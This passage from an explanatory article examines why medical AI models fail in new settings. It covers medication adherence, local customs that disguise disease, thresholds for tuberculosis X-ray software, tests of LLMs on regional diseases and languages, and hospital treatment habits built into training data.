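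The direct studies may have tested patients whom doctors already suspected of not taking their tablets, which would inflate the 46%. But the gap of about 20 percentage points is consistent with many patients saying they take tablets they do not take. The gap also means that a model given a questionnaire answer or a refill record as its adherence input would still label many non-takers as resistant.

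Some specialists therefore test for non-adherence before they treat. *Screening for non-adherence to antihypertensive treatment* (Patel, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) describes a clinic that added a urine assay to the assessment of 34 patients referred for renal denervation, the procedure on the kidney nerves. The Korean document mentions a cheaper method, prescribing a single tablet that combines blood pressure drugs with a statin. If the patient's cholesterol does not fall, the patient is probably not taking the tablet.

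Such checks are unusual in ordinary practice. In *Cultural and systemic determinants of medication adherence management*, a survey of 390 Jordanian pharmacists and physicians, 76.4% said they often relied on patients' own reports, but only 28.2% often counted pills and 12.6% often used electronic monitoring. Among the physicians, 68.4% often judged adherence by whether the treatment was working. This is the inference in the calculation above, and without a good estimate of q, physicians who make it cannot tell a patient who skips tablets from one whose drug has failed.

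### The stronger drug or the cheaper one

Adherence can also change which treatment is better. Suppose that, in patients who take every dose, drug A cuts the risk of a heart attack by 30% and a cheaper drug B cuts it by 24%. At the local clinic, patients take half their doses of A and three quarters of their doses of B. If the benefit is proportional to the share of doses taken, A cuts the risk by 0.50 × 30% = 15% and B by 0.75 × 24% = 18%, so B is the better choice. A would be better only if patients took more than 60% of its doses, because 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60.

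A model trained on trials that gave patients free drugs and regular reminders will recommend A. Given local adherence rates, it would recommend B instead, but B is better only on average. Suppose that half the patients can afford A and would take every dose of either drug, a quarter can afford only B and would take every dose of it, and the last quarter would take neither. A doctor who asks patients what they can afford can give A to the first half and B to the next quarter, which raises the average reduction in risk to 0.50 × 30% + 0.25 × 24% = 21%.

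In this version of the example, each patient takes all of a drug or none of it, so the average benefit is proportional to the share of patients who take it. If patients take only some of their doses, the result depends on how the drug works. The table shows the results if the benefit grows with the square root of the share of doses taken, so that the early doses matter most, or with its square, so that missing a few doses greatly reduces the benefit.

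| Benefit grows with | Drug A, half the doses | Drug B, three quarters of the doses |
|---|---|---|
| The share of doses | 15% | 18% |
| Its square root | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| Its square | 7.5% | 13.5% |

The effect of statins is probably closer to the square root, since half the usual dose still gives well over half the fall in cholesterol. For such a drug, cost matters less than the simple calculation suggests, and the stronger drug may still be the better choice.

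For other drugs, partial use can be much worse than the proportional rule implies. When someone takes HIV drugs irregularly, the virus can multiply while a little of the drug is still present, which favours resistant strains. The resistance can persist after regular doses resume and rule out other drugs later, although missed doses do less harm with modern combinations than with the early ones. Antibiotics carry a similar risk when doses are too low or too far apart, but stopping early is not always harmful, because short courses work as well as long ones for several common infections. With antiseizure drugs, a few missed tablets can bring on a seizure, and stopping suddenly can cause a prolonged one. A patient who takes 90% of the doses may therefore get much less than 90% of the protection, and a drug that stays in the body longer may be safer even if it is slightly weaker.

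### Making drugs free, simpler or cheaper

Choudhry and colleagues tested whether free medication improves adherence and health. They enrolled 5,855 patients under 65 who had recently left hospital after a heart attack. All were insured by the American company Aetna, which helped fund the trial. The researchers randomized the employers and other organizations that sponsored the insurance plans. In one group, patients paid nothing for statins, beta-blockers and two related classes of blood pressure drug. The other patients paid their usual charges, which averaged about $13 to $25 a month for each kind of drug.

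Patients with the usual charges had a supply of these drugs on only 36% to 49% of days, depending on the class. Free drugs raised these figures by four to six percentage points. The main outcome was a first major vascular event or a procedure to reopen or bypass a coronary artery. Its rate was 17.6 per 100 person-years with free drugs and 18.8 with the usual charges, a difference that could easily be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.04). Among the secondary outcomes, first major vascular events, excluding procedures, fell by 14% (0.74 to 0.99), and total events and procedures fell by 11% (0.80 to 0.99). Patients given free drugs spent about a quarter less, and total spending did not rise.

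The proportional rule helps explain the weak main result. Average adherence to all of the drugs rose from about 39% to 44%. If the drugs together halve the risk for someone who takes every dose, that rise would lower the event rate by only about 3%. Even perfect drugs would have lowered it by only about 8%, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction. A 14% fall is more than the extra tablets could plausibly explain under that rule, so luck may have contributed to the secondary results. The American College of Cardiology's *Post-Myocardial Infarction Free Rx Event and Economic Evaluation* (2011) offers other reasons for the negative main result, including a delay of about six weeks before the free drugs began and the exclusion of older patients, who are at higher risk and might have benefited more.

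The trial also showed that price explained little of the adherence problem among insured patients. Those who got free statins still lacked a supply on 45% of days. Free statins could improve adherence much more among uninsured patients, but the trial didn't enroll any.

A polypill combines several drugs in one tablet, which makes treatment simpler and often cheaper. In the SECURE trial (Castellano, Pocock and colleagues, 2022), 2,499 older patients who had had a heart attack in the previous six months received either usual care or a polypill of aspirin, ramipril (a blood pressure drug) and atorvastatin (a statin). Over a median of three years, 9.5% of the polypill group and 12.7% of the usual-care group died of cardiovascular causes, had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke, or had an urgent procedure on the coronary arteries. After two years, 74% of the polypill group reported high adherence,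 compared with 63% of the usual-care group. But blood pressure and cholesterol were almost the same in both groups, so better adherence may not explain the whole benefit. Patients also knew which treatment they were getting, which may have influenced what they reported.

Gagne, Choudhry and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic and Brand-Name Statins on Patient Outcomes*, compared brand-name statins with their cheaper generic versions, using insurance claims from 90,111 Americans aged 65 or older who had just started a statin. They matched the 6,380 patients on a brand-name drug to similar patients on the generic. Patients who started on generics had a supply of the drug on 77% of days, compared with 71% for brand names, and their rate of death or hospital admission for a stroke or acute heart disease was 8% lower (confidence interval 1% to 14%). This difference disappeared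 when the researchers followed patients only until they quit the drug. The researchers took this as a sign that adherence explained the difference.

This was not a randomized trial, and Teva, a large maker of generic drugs, paid for it. The benefit is again larger than the rule predicts. The statin trials that Gagne and colleagues cite imply that full use cuts major vascular events by about a third, so six extra percentage points of adherence should lower the rate by about 2% or 3%. That figure is still within the study's margin of error, so chance could explain the difference. Patients on generics may also have differed in ways that the claims did not show.

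### Why people who take their tablets do better anyway

The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in the 1960s, gave men who had survived a heart attack either a placebo or one of several drugs, including clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol. In 1980 its researchers reported that about 15% of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died within five years, compared with about 25% of those who took less. On its own, this difference looks like strong evidence for the drug.

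But the placebo group showed the same pattern. About 15% of the men who took their placebo faithfully died within five years, against about 28% of those who did not, even though the capsules contained no active drug. Adjusting for some 40 baseline characteristics narrowed the gap only to about 16% against 26%. Overall, mortality was nearly the same on clofibrate as on placebo.

Researchers call this the healthy-adherer effect. People who take their tablets regularly may also smoke less, eat better, keep appointments or have more help at home. Poor health can also cause poor adherence, since someone who is becoming seriously ill may stop taking preventive drugs. Gagne and colleagues tried to allow for both by matching patients on their use of screening and vaccination and on signs of frailty.

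The placebo result means that adherence can predict survival very well even when it is a poor measure of what a drug does. A model trained on refill records would correctly predict that patients who collect their tablets will live longer. But if a doctor used it to estimate how much another patient would benefit from being persuaded to take them, the estimate would wrongly include the effects of money, health and family support as part of the drug's effect.

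Leaving non-adherent patients out of the training data does not solve the problem. Liang and colleagues tried this with models that predicted whether a patient's blood pressure would be normal at the next visit. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When a quarter of the training patients were non-adherent, removing them raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.695 to 0.71, and the researchers tested the models only on patients who took their drugs. Differences in error rates between Black and other patients also shrank.

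In the same paper, removing non-adherent patients reversed estimates of how one drug affects systolic pressure compared with another, but the largest reversal was about a fifth of a millimetre of mercury, too small to matter to any patient. The remaining patients may also have had healthier habits than those removed. Notes recorded non-adherence in 27% of Black patients and 20% of White patients, so excluding non-adherent patients removes a larger share of Black patients, for whom the model most needs data.

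### Can a model predict who will stop?

Missing information about adherence would matter less if a model could predict from the record which patients would stop treatment. Bashir and colleagues report AUCs of 0.70 to 0.95 for models that predict non-adherence in various chronic diseases, but few research groups had tested their models on patients from elsewhere. *Use of AI to Predict and Support Medication Adherence* (Pezzolato, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies in breast cancer, nine of which developed prediction models. The AUCs ranged from 0.61 to a perfect 1.00. The reviewers judged every study to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the researchers had not checked calibration or had reported too little. Three of the studies analysed 32 patients or fewer, few enough that a model can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

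More careful testing tends to lower a model's score. In *Associations between medication beliefs and medication adherence*, a 2026 study of hospital patients with chronic lung disease, a model that predicted who would not use their inhalers properly had an AUC of 0.752, which fell to 0.700 after the researchers corrected for overfitting.

A model that predicts non-adherence with an AUC of about 0.70 is of limited help with an individual patient. At one possible threshold, it might have a sensitivity and specificity of 65% each. In a clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients do not take their tablets, it would correctly flag 195 of them and wrongly flag 245 patients who do. More than half of the flagged patients would be taking their tablets, so a doctor who changed treatment because of a flag would usually be wrong about the patient's adherence. The flags would still be good enough to decide whom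 a nurse should ring first.

Models predict adherence much better when they include measurements of what the patient does. People with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops at night, often use a machine that holds the airway open with air pressure and logs its own use. In a small pilot study, *Development of an Intelligent Clinical Decision Support System*, a model that used only pre-treatment information predicted adherence after a year with an AUC of 0.71. Adding the early usage log raised the AUC to 0.91. That figure may be too high, but the paper cites a study of 2,180 patients that also used early data and reached 0.85 at one year. Most tablets have no such log, so a clinic would have to use refill records, assays or questions to the patient instead.

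### Whether language models ask about the tablets

An LLM talking with a patient could ask whether they are taking the drug and can afford it. Direct tests of whether models do this are scarce, and the closest ones are small. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) used a simulated patient with diabetes who had been vomiting since the night before and had skipped insulin because they weren't eating, a combination that can be fatal within days. The patient revealed medical details only when the model asked, and the script had them eventually state an unsafe plan. Before that point, diabetes came up in one of three conversations under ordinary conditions and in none of three when the researchers gave the model an extra instruction.

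In the same experiment, a patient with calf pain had recently taken a long car journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The journey came up in all six conversations, so the models could evidently ask a relevant question when the symptom suggested it. Six conversations about vomiting are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the vomiting patient skipped insulin because of illness rather than cost. But vomiting does not itself suggest a missed drug, and neither does high blood pressure.

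Models change their advice when the prompt mentions a patient's finances, though the change may not help. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* gave ten LLMs the same digestive complaints with different descriptions of the patient and collected 136,000 responses. When the description included a low income, the odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment rose by 49%, and unemployment had almost the same effect. The researchers asked about matters such as diagnosis and further tests, so the results don't show whether the models would have suggested a cheaper drug. They do show that an LLM can treat poverty as a sign of mental illness, when the more obvious consequence is trouble paying for treatment.

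*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from LLMs, includes a case in which a frightened patient with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes has no insurance and does not know how to pay for insulin. A good answer must acknowledge the fear and name specific sources of affordable insulin, such as manufacturers' assistance programmes and community health centres that charge according to income. An answer with several paragraphs of comfort and one line about "patient assistance programs" fails. The example sources are American, and a patient in Jordan would need a different list.

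## How do places and local customs change the way a disease looks?

A model can do worse in a new place because a disease is more or less common there, or because the disease looks different in the people who have it. Developers can confuse these effects because both lower accuracy, but adjusting the model for local prevalence does little when the disease looks different.

Suppose a classifier for an infectious rash has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows its results for 1,000 people in three towns. The rash is rare in one town and common in the other two. In one of the towns where it is common, most people treat it with a cream that hides its usual signs, which lowers the classifier's sensitivity to 50%.

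| | Rare (2%) | Common (20%) | Common (20%) and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the rash | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Sick people flagged | 18 | 180 | 100 |
| Sick people missed | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy people flagged by mistake | 98 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who have it | 15.5% | 69% | 56% |
| Share of cleared people who have it | 0.2% | 2.7% | 12% |

Higher prevalence alone raises the positive predictive value from 15.5% to 69%, and the classifier still finds 90% of people with the disease. The cream increases missed cases from 2 to 10 in every 100 people tested. A developer who corrected only for prevalence would tell doctors in the town with the cream that a patient cleared by the classifier has a 2.7% chance of having the disease, when the true figure is 12%.

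If the classifier returns a score, the clinic can lower the threshold to flag more people, which helps when disguised cases still score higher than healthy people. If the cream makes an infected patch score like healthy skin, a lower threshold flags healthy skin at the same rate as infected skin. Antibiotics taken before a lumbar puncture can similarly make a meningitis patient's culture look like a healthy person's.

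### Four customs and what they do to the body

Ringworm is a fungal infection that usually forms a ring with a red, scaly edge. Much of the redness comes from the skin's immune reaction to the fungus. Pharmacies in India sell cheap creams that combine a strong steroid with an antifungal and an antibiotic. Indian rules have required a prescription for many of these creams since 2018, but pharmacies often sell them without one. The steroid calms the immune reaction, so the itching fades and the patient thinks the cream is working while the fungus spreads. The edge may blur or vanish, or new rings may form inside old ones. Dermatologists call this tinea incognito. In many surveys of Indian skin clinics, half or more of the patients with ringworm had already used a steroid cream, though people with stubborn infections are the most likely to see a specialist. A skin scraping viewed under a microscope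 usually still shows the fungus.

A classifier trained mainly on untreated ringworm would probably label such a patch as eczema or psoriasis, although this is an inference, not a test result. The error would matter because doctors commonly treat both conditions with steroid creams.

In Kashmir, people keep warm in winter by holding a kangri, a clay pot of embers in a wicker basket, under a loose cloak against the thighs or belly. Years of heat leave a net-like brown discoloration, and after decades some users develop squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, at the same spot. Doctors in Kashmir have described the cancer since the 1860s. The evidence that heat causes it is mostly case series, but the tumours' position is persuasive, because in fair-skinned populations this cancer typically grows on sun-damaged skin on the face, ears and hands. A model trained on fair-skinned patients would probably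 underestimate the risk that an ulcer on the inner thigh is cancer, and a close-up photograph may not show where on the body the ulcer is, though nobody appears to have tested this either.

Some people in coastal Andhra Pradesh, most of them women, smoke cigars with the lit end inside the mouth. This exposes the hard palate, where oral cancer is otherwise uncommon, to heat and smoke. In *Reverse smoking in Andhra Pradesh, India*, Pindborg, Mehta and colleagues (1971) examined 10,169 villagers, more than four in ten of whom smoked this way. They found white patches, ulcers and colour changes on the palate mostly in these smokers. Pipe smokers elsewhere also get a white palate with red dots, but theirs almost never becomes malignant. A classifier trained on pipe smokers might therefore name the lesion correctly in a reverse smoker but would probably call it harmless, missing the risk of cancer.

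Traditional eye cosmetics such as surma and kohl can consist largely of lead sulphide, and children swallow it when they rub their eyes and then put their fingers in their mouths. Some traditional remedies also contain lead. Saper, Phillips and colleagues (2008) bought 193 Ayurvedic products online, from American and Indian manufacturers, and found lead, mercury or arsenic in about a fifth of them. Lead poisoning may cause stomach pain, constipation, tiredness and anaemia, or no symptoms. A model that reads blood counts would probably predict iron deficiency, a far more common cause of anaemia with small red cells. Its training data might contain the same mistake if doctors recorded iron deficiency without ordering a lead test. A blood lead test would correct the diagnosis if somebody thought to order one.

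Local data could fix some of these problems. With enough biopsies from Kashmir, a model could learn that ulcers on the thigh are dangerous there. But local data would not show whether a particular child wears surma, since even neighbouring families in London may differ in whether they use it.

### Skin photographs

Classifiers for skin disease can fail on dark skin even when no local custom affects how the disease looks. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested three classifiers on 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, all with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. One classifier detected 69% of the malignant lesions on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. Another detected 41% and 12%. Training the models further on images from the same diverse collection closed the gap between skin tones.

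This result suggests that missing examples, rather than a limit of photography, caused much of the gap. But the models are old, and dark-skinned patients in California are a poor substitute for patients in a tropical clinic, who may have different diseases and may seek care later. Yotsu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning for AI-based diagnosis of skin-related neglected tropical diseases*, trained classifiers on about 1,700 photographs from West Africa showing Buruli ulcer, leprosy, mycetoma, scabies or yaws. The classifiers identified the disease in more than 70% of cases, which is encouraging for such a small collection, and improved with more training images. However, they had to choose among only five diseases, and a clinic also treats eczema, burns and ordinary ringworm.

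In *Designing AI Algorithms to Suit Local Context*, Muhammed, Matiza and Delahunt describe a collection of African cervical images, many of which showed regional characteristics or other diseases that revealed their country of origin. If most cancers in the training set came from one country, a classifier could use signs of that country as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The paper also notes that the dominant species of malaria parasite varies by region, so software that reads blood slides needs examples of the local species. Differences in how clinics prepare their slides are another problem, perhaps the greatest one for automated malaria diagnosis.

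### Choosing a threshold for tuberculosis

Field evidence is much richer for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended it for screening since 2021 and had approved six products by June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The recommendation is conditional and covers people aged 15 and over, for whom the software may replace a human reader. Each program gives the X-ray a score, and the clinic has to decide how high it must be before testing the patient's sputum.

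No single threshold suits every clinic. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports accuracy only as ranges, because methodological problems prevented reviewers from pooling results across programs or evaluations. WHO advises health programmes to set the threshold with local data, and a 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, helps them do so.

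A model's decision threshold can fail at a new hospital even when the model still ranks patients well. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai system for several chest conditions on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals across Thailand. The system's average AUC was 0.970, close to the 0.994 at the hospital where it was developed. But its scores were distributed differently at the other hospitals, so the original threshold no longer fit. A hospital can keep the model in this case and choose a new threshold.

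The mismatch may be much larger between image collections. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tested several models at fixed thresholds on X-rays from different sources. One model, CheXficient, kept a sensitivity of at least 93%, but its specificity was 86% on images from Montgomery County in the United States, 76% on images from Shenzhen in China, and 16% on a benchmark called TBX11K. That benchmark deliberately includes people with other lung diseases, which may explain part of the drop in specificity. At 16% specificity, the software would flag most people without tuberculosis for a sputum test.

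The largest of the recent field studies comes from Uganda. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) used the program qXR to screen 52,835 people in tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs. For most of the study, they asked everyone who scored at least 0.1 to give sputum, which they tested for the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. They estimated the following results at two thresholds.

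| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the manufacturer's recommendation | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% |

Under 1% of the people screened had tuberculosis, so lowering the threshold would require about 110 extra sputum tests per 1,000 people to find roughly one more case. A programme with spare tests might accept that, but one that runs out of test cartridges every month probably would not. Nobody with a score below 0.1 was tested, and the sensitivities assume that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis. If 0.3% did, sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold would be only 65.6%.

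The same score also corresponded to different risks within the Ugandan population. A man aged 15 to 39 had a 2% chance of a positive sputum test at a score of 0.47, but a woman of 40 or over reached that risk only at 0.89. Tuberculosis was about four times as common in men, and older people more often had abnormal lungs for other reasons. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Most patients with tuberculosis would have been classified the same way with or without separate thresholds.

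Tuberculosis is harder to detect on an X-ray in patients with advanced HIV. Cavities in the lungs, a typical sign of tuberculosis on an X-ray, form largely through the immune system's response to the bacteria. HIV weakens that response, so a patient can be seriously ill with tuberculosis and still have a normal-looking X-ray. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) studied 238 patients at a clinic for advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique, which used a newer version of qXR.

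| Software's reading | Patients | Diagnosed with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143 | 43 |
| Abnormal, not suggestive of tuberculosis | 27 | 15 |
| Suggestive of tuberculosis (0.5 or above) | 68 | 58 |

At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software flagged 58 of the 116 patients with a tuberculosis diagnosis, a sensitivity of 50%. Its specificity was 92%. Flagging every abnormal X-ray would raise sensitivity only to 63% and lower specificity to 82%, so the lower threshold that Camps and colleagues suggest studying for these patients could help only a little. The software classed the X-rays of the other 43 patients with tuberculosis as normal, typically with scores below 0.1. The table's three categories imply an AUC of roughly 0.74, compared with 0.92 in Uganda, so the software was worse at ranking these patients, which a different threshold would not fix.

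The Maputo figures are uncertain. Laboratory tests confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses, and doctors made the rest on clinical grounds, so some of the patients with normal X-rays may not have had tuberculosis. But the software flagged only 13 of the 24 confirmed cases (54%), close to the overall figure, which suggests that doubtful diagnoses don't fully explain why it missed so many patients. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about half of the clinic's new patients got a software reading.

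Other evidence suggests that HIV usually has a smaller effect. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV* cites an analysis in which the sensitivity of two programs, including qXR, was about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV, while a third, Lunit, had no statistically significant drop. The patients in Maputo had advanced disease, so a larger drop there is plausible. The difference between programs also suggests that better-trained programs could detect some of the missed cases. When the X-ray really is normal, a clinic needs another test, such as a urine test for a component of the bacterium.

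Earlier tuberculosis causes the opposite error, because scars from an old infection can resemble a current one. Scott et al. (2025) point out that chest X-rays have low specificity where HIV and past tuberculosis are common. In Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues' (2025) *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, 37% of the 1,890 participants had HIV and 24% reported earlier tuberculosis. A single threshold for Lusaka would therefore be a compromise, because the software tends to miss disease in some patients and flag old scars in others.

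### Knowing about a disease and suspecting it

Current LLMs can probably explain the kangri, reverse smoking or lead in surma when asked, because their training text includes descriptions of all three. But a doctor who has never heard of a kangri won't know to ask about it. The doctor will describe an ulcer on the thigh, and the model's reply must then mention the custom or include a question about how the patient keeps warm.

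No published study seems to have tested LLMs on these four customs. The closest evidence, on infections that are common in some regions and rare in others, is mixed.

An early test used TRINDS, a set of questions about tropical and infectious diseases. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) describes its invented patients, one for each of 52 diseases. Each patient has general and more specific symptoms, a home in a region where the disease is common, and local risk factors such as sleeping without a mosquito net. In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) gave these cases to Gemini Ultra, a Google model. It named the correct disease in 61.5% of cases when given the full description and 46.8% when given only the symptoms. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers changed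 the patients' location to San Francisco, and it fell least when the description still included all the symptoms and risk factors.

Location helps in such a test partly because the creators originally gave every patient a home where the disease was likely. A model that relied heavily on geography would therefore score well. But a real clinic in San Francisco occasionally sees a traveller with malaria, and the same reliance on geography could cause a missed diagnosis there. Gemini Ultra is also long out of date.

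*Large language models and their performance for the diagnosis of histoplasmosis* (Nacher, Françoise and Adenis, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model will suggest a disease that the prompt doesn't name. Histoplasmosis is a fungal infection that can kill people with advanced HIV, and doctors in South America often mistake it for tuberculosis. The researchers removed the name of the fungus from 20 descriptions of real patients and, in March 2025, asked each model for possible diagnoses.

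| Model | Cases in which it suggested histoplasmosis |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 18 of 20 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 15 of 20 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 3 of 20 |

For the two ChatGPT models, the counts include answers that mentioned a fungal infection without naming histoplasmosis. Gemini and DeepSeek could almost certainly have described histoplasmosis if asked about it, but they did not suggest it in 17 of the 20 cases. Changing every location to Indianapolis, a city known for the infection, raised ChatGPT 4.0's count to 16 but did not help ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini or DeepSeek.

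The test also partly supports the optimists. ChatGPT 3.5 had missed 16 of the same 20 cases about a year earlier, and Copilot's result shows that a model can suggest the disease without a hint. However, half of the descriptions came from published case reports, so some models may have been trained on them. All the patients had histoplasmosis, so a model that suggested it for everyone with HIV would have scored 20 out of 20. Nacher and colleagues recommend testing models on patients without the disease.

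More recent evidence from Brazil suggests that current models handle regional diseases well. In *Beyond English benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,892 case reports in Brazilian medical journals, 219 of them about tropical diseases such as leprosy and Chagas disease. Four models diagnosed diseases endemic to Brazil more accurately than the cases as a whole. The researchers conclude that the models' training text covers tropical diseases adequately.

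But the models received the patient's examination results along with the history, after a Brazilian doctor had already suspected something and ordered the tests. When Souza and colleagues instead asked the models which tests to order, the hardest of the four tasks, every model scored below 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how many of the reference tests a model lists with how many of its suggestions match. This scoring may be too severe, since doctors can reasonably choose different tests and a case report lists only those that one team used. Even so, a doctor has to think of lead poisoning or a fungus to order the right test, and good results on completed case reports do not show whether a model can do this.

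Models also did badly on patients who had not yet been diagnosed. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on records from first visits to four Nigerian hospitals, which included symptoms, vital signs and details such as animal contact and water supply. The models had to decide whether an illness was viral, such as Lassa fever, or not, such as malaria. Four open LLMs did no better than guessing when given only the patient's record. A random forest, a much simpler model that the researchers trained on local cases, was right 79% of the time.

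A rule that never predicted a virus would have done almost as well as that 79%, because about 74% of the labelled cases were non-viral. The random forest's AUC of 0.84 is better evidence that it had learned something useful. Summaries of local cases and the outcomes of similar patients improved the LLMs' answers, but the random forest still did better. When the LLMs were given its predictions, their answers sometimes departed from them and ended up less accurate. The largest of these LLMs had 120 billion parameters, and stronger models may use such information better. The result still shows that a model can lack information about the local pattern of disease even when its training text covers every disease involved.

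A model may not use the patient's country sensibly even when the prompt names it. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, gave two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, the same records of people in Bangladesh and changed only the country. Of 65 people whom both models had correctly identified as having chronic kidney disease, Qwen3 detected as few as 50 when the prompt named a different country. Mistral's answers changed less. The countries that produced similar answers did not resemble one another in kidney disease or health care, so the models were evidently not adjusting for local prevalence.

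The experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Munira and Kabir kept only people whom both models had classified correctly when described as Bangladeshi, so changing the country name could introduce mistakes but not correct any. The models are also very small by current standards. But clinics with poor internet connections may well choose small models that run on a local computer, and the problem would affect them in practice.

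### The language of the question

Patients and doctors in many countries describe symptoms in languages other than English, and a model may understand them less well or make assumptions about where they live.

LLMs' understanding drops most in languages with little written medical material. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 LLMs in 12 languages and found that nearly all did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Further training on medical text in the 12 languages raised one small model's average accuracy from 42.0% to 57.3%, with especially large gains in the African languages. Most of the questions were translations of exam-style material, so they test whether a model understands Yoruba but not whether it knows which diseases are common in a Yoruba-speaking town. Yang and colleagues say future tests should also include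 regional disease patterns.

The gap in models' diagnostic performance between English and French is small and may be closing. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded five models on 180 cases written in French and translated into English. Four models scored better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points out of 18. OpenAI's o3, one of the newer models in the test, had almost the same overall score in both languages. On the final diagnosis alone, only Llama-3.1-405B did significantly better in English.

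The Brazilian test found a larger effect. All four models named the correct diagnosis more often in English than in Portuguese, by 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points. They included Sabiá-4, whose developer had trained it further on Portuguese text. Most models did about equally well in both languages at listing possible diagnoses, recommending tests and planning treatment. A doctor in Rio de Janeiro might therefore get a more accurate single diagnosis by translating the case into English first, though translation can lose the local name of a remedy or symptom.

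A model may also infer the patient's location from the language of the conversation. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same patient to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The patient was a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of dangerous pressure in the skull. The model rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic conversations, 20% of the Chinese, 13% of the Spanish and none of the Hindi or Japanese.

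The Japanese description, translated into English, led to an emergency recommendation in 37% of runs, so a failure to understand the symptoms probably isn't the explanation. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised the rate for Hindi from 0% to 73%. Adding Mumbai to the English version lowered it from 30% to 0%. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's usual medical practice. This would suit a Japanese speaker in Tokyo but could delay treatment for a Hindi speaker in San Francisco.

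Inferred location cannot be the whole explanation, because when the patient was explicitly in the United States, the rate was 97% in Chinese and 40% in English for the same symptoms. The experiment used only one model and one set of symptoms, and no clinicians judged which advice was right. Wong recommends that a triage system ask where the patient is before it gives advice.

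## How do one health system's habits become a model's defaults?

Medical records reflect care as well as illness. A blood result is in the record because a doctor ordered the test, and a patient who would have died at home may be recorded as a survivor because a hospital treated her in time. A model trained on these records learns the hospital's habits along with the course of the disease, and applies both to new patients.

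A health system's habits also affect how much data each patient has. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at an American academic medical centre and its affiliated hospitals. Patients with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and drug orders on nearly seven times as many. Developers who include only patients with plenty of data will therefore train their model on an unusually sick group.

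### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, and one rule gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

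The rule described the data correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. The risk that the model learned is

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, home) × P(home | asthma).

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they are sent home. If a hospital gives 95% of them intensive care, their average risk is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%, well below the 11% for all patients in the data that Caruana and colleagues used. At a hospital that gives intensive care to only 40% and sends the rest home, the average would be 17%. A doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know the 25% risk, but a model trained on the first hospital's data would predict 6%.

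The 6% is an average over treatments, much as the meningitis forecast was an average over earlier antibiotics. Here, though, asking the patient would not help, because the treatment has not happened yet. More records from the same hospital would not help much either, because it sent so few of its asthma patients home. Caruana notes in his talk that collecting the right data would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold care from people who need it.

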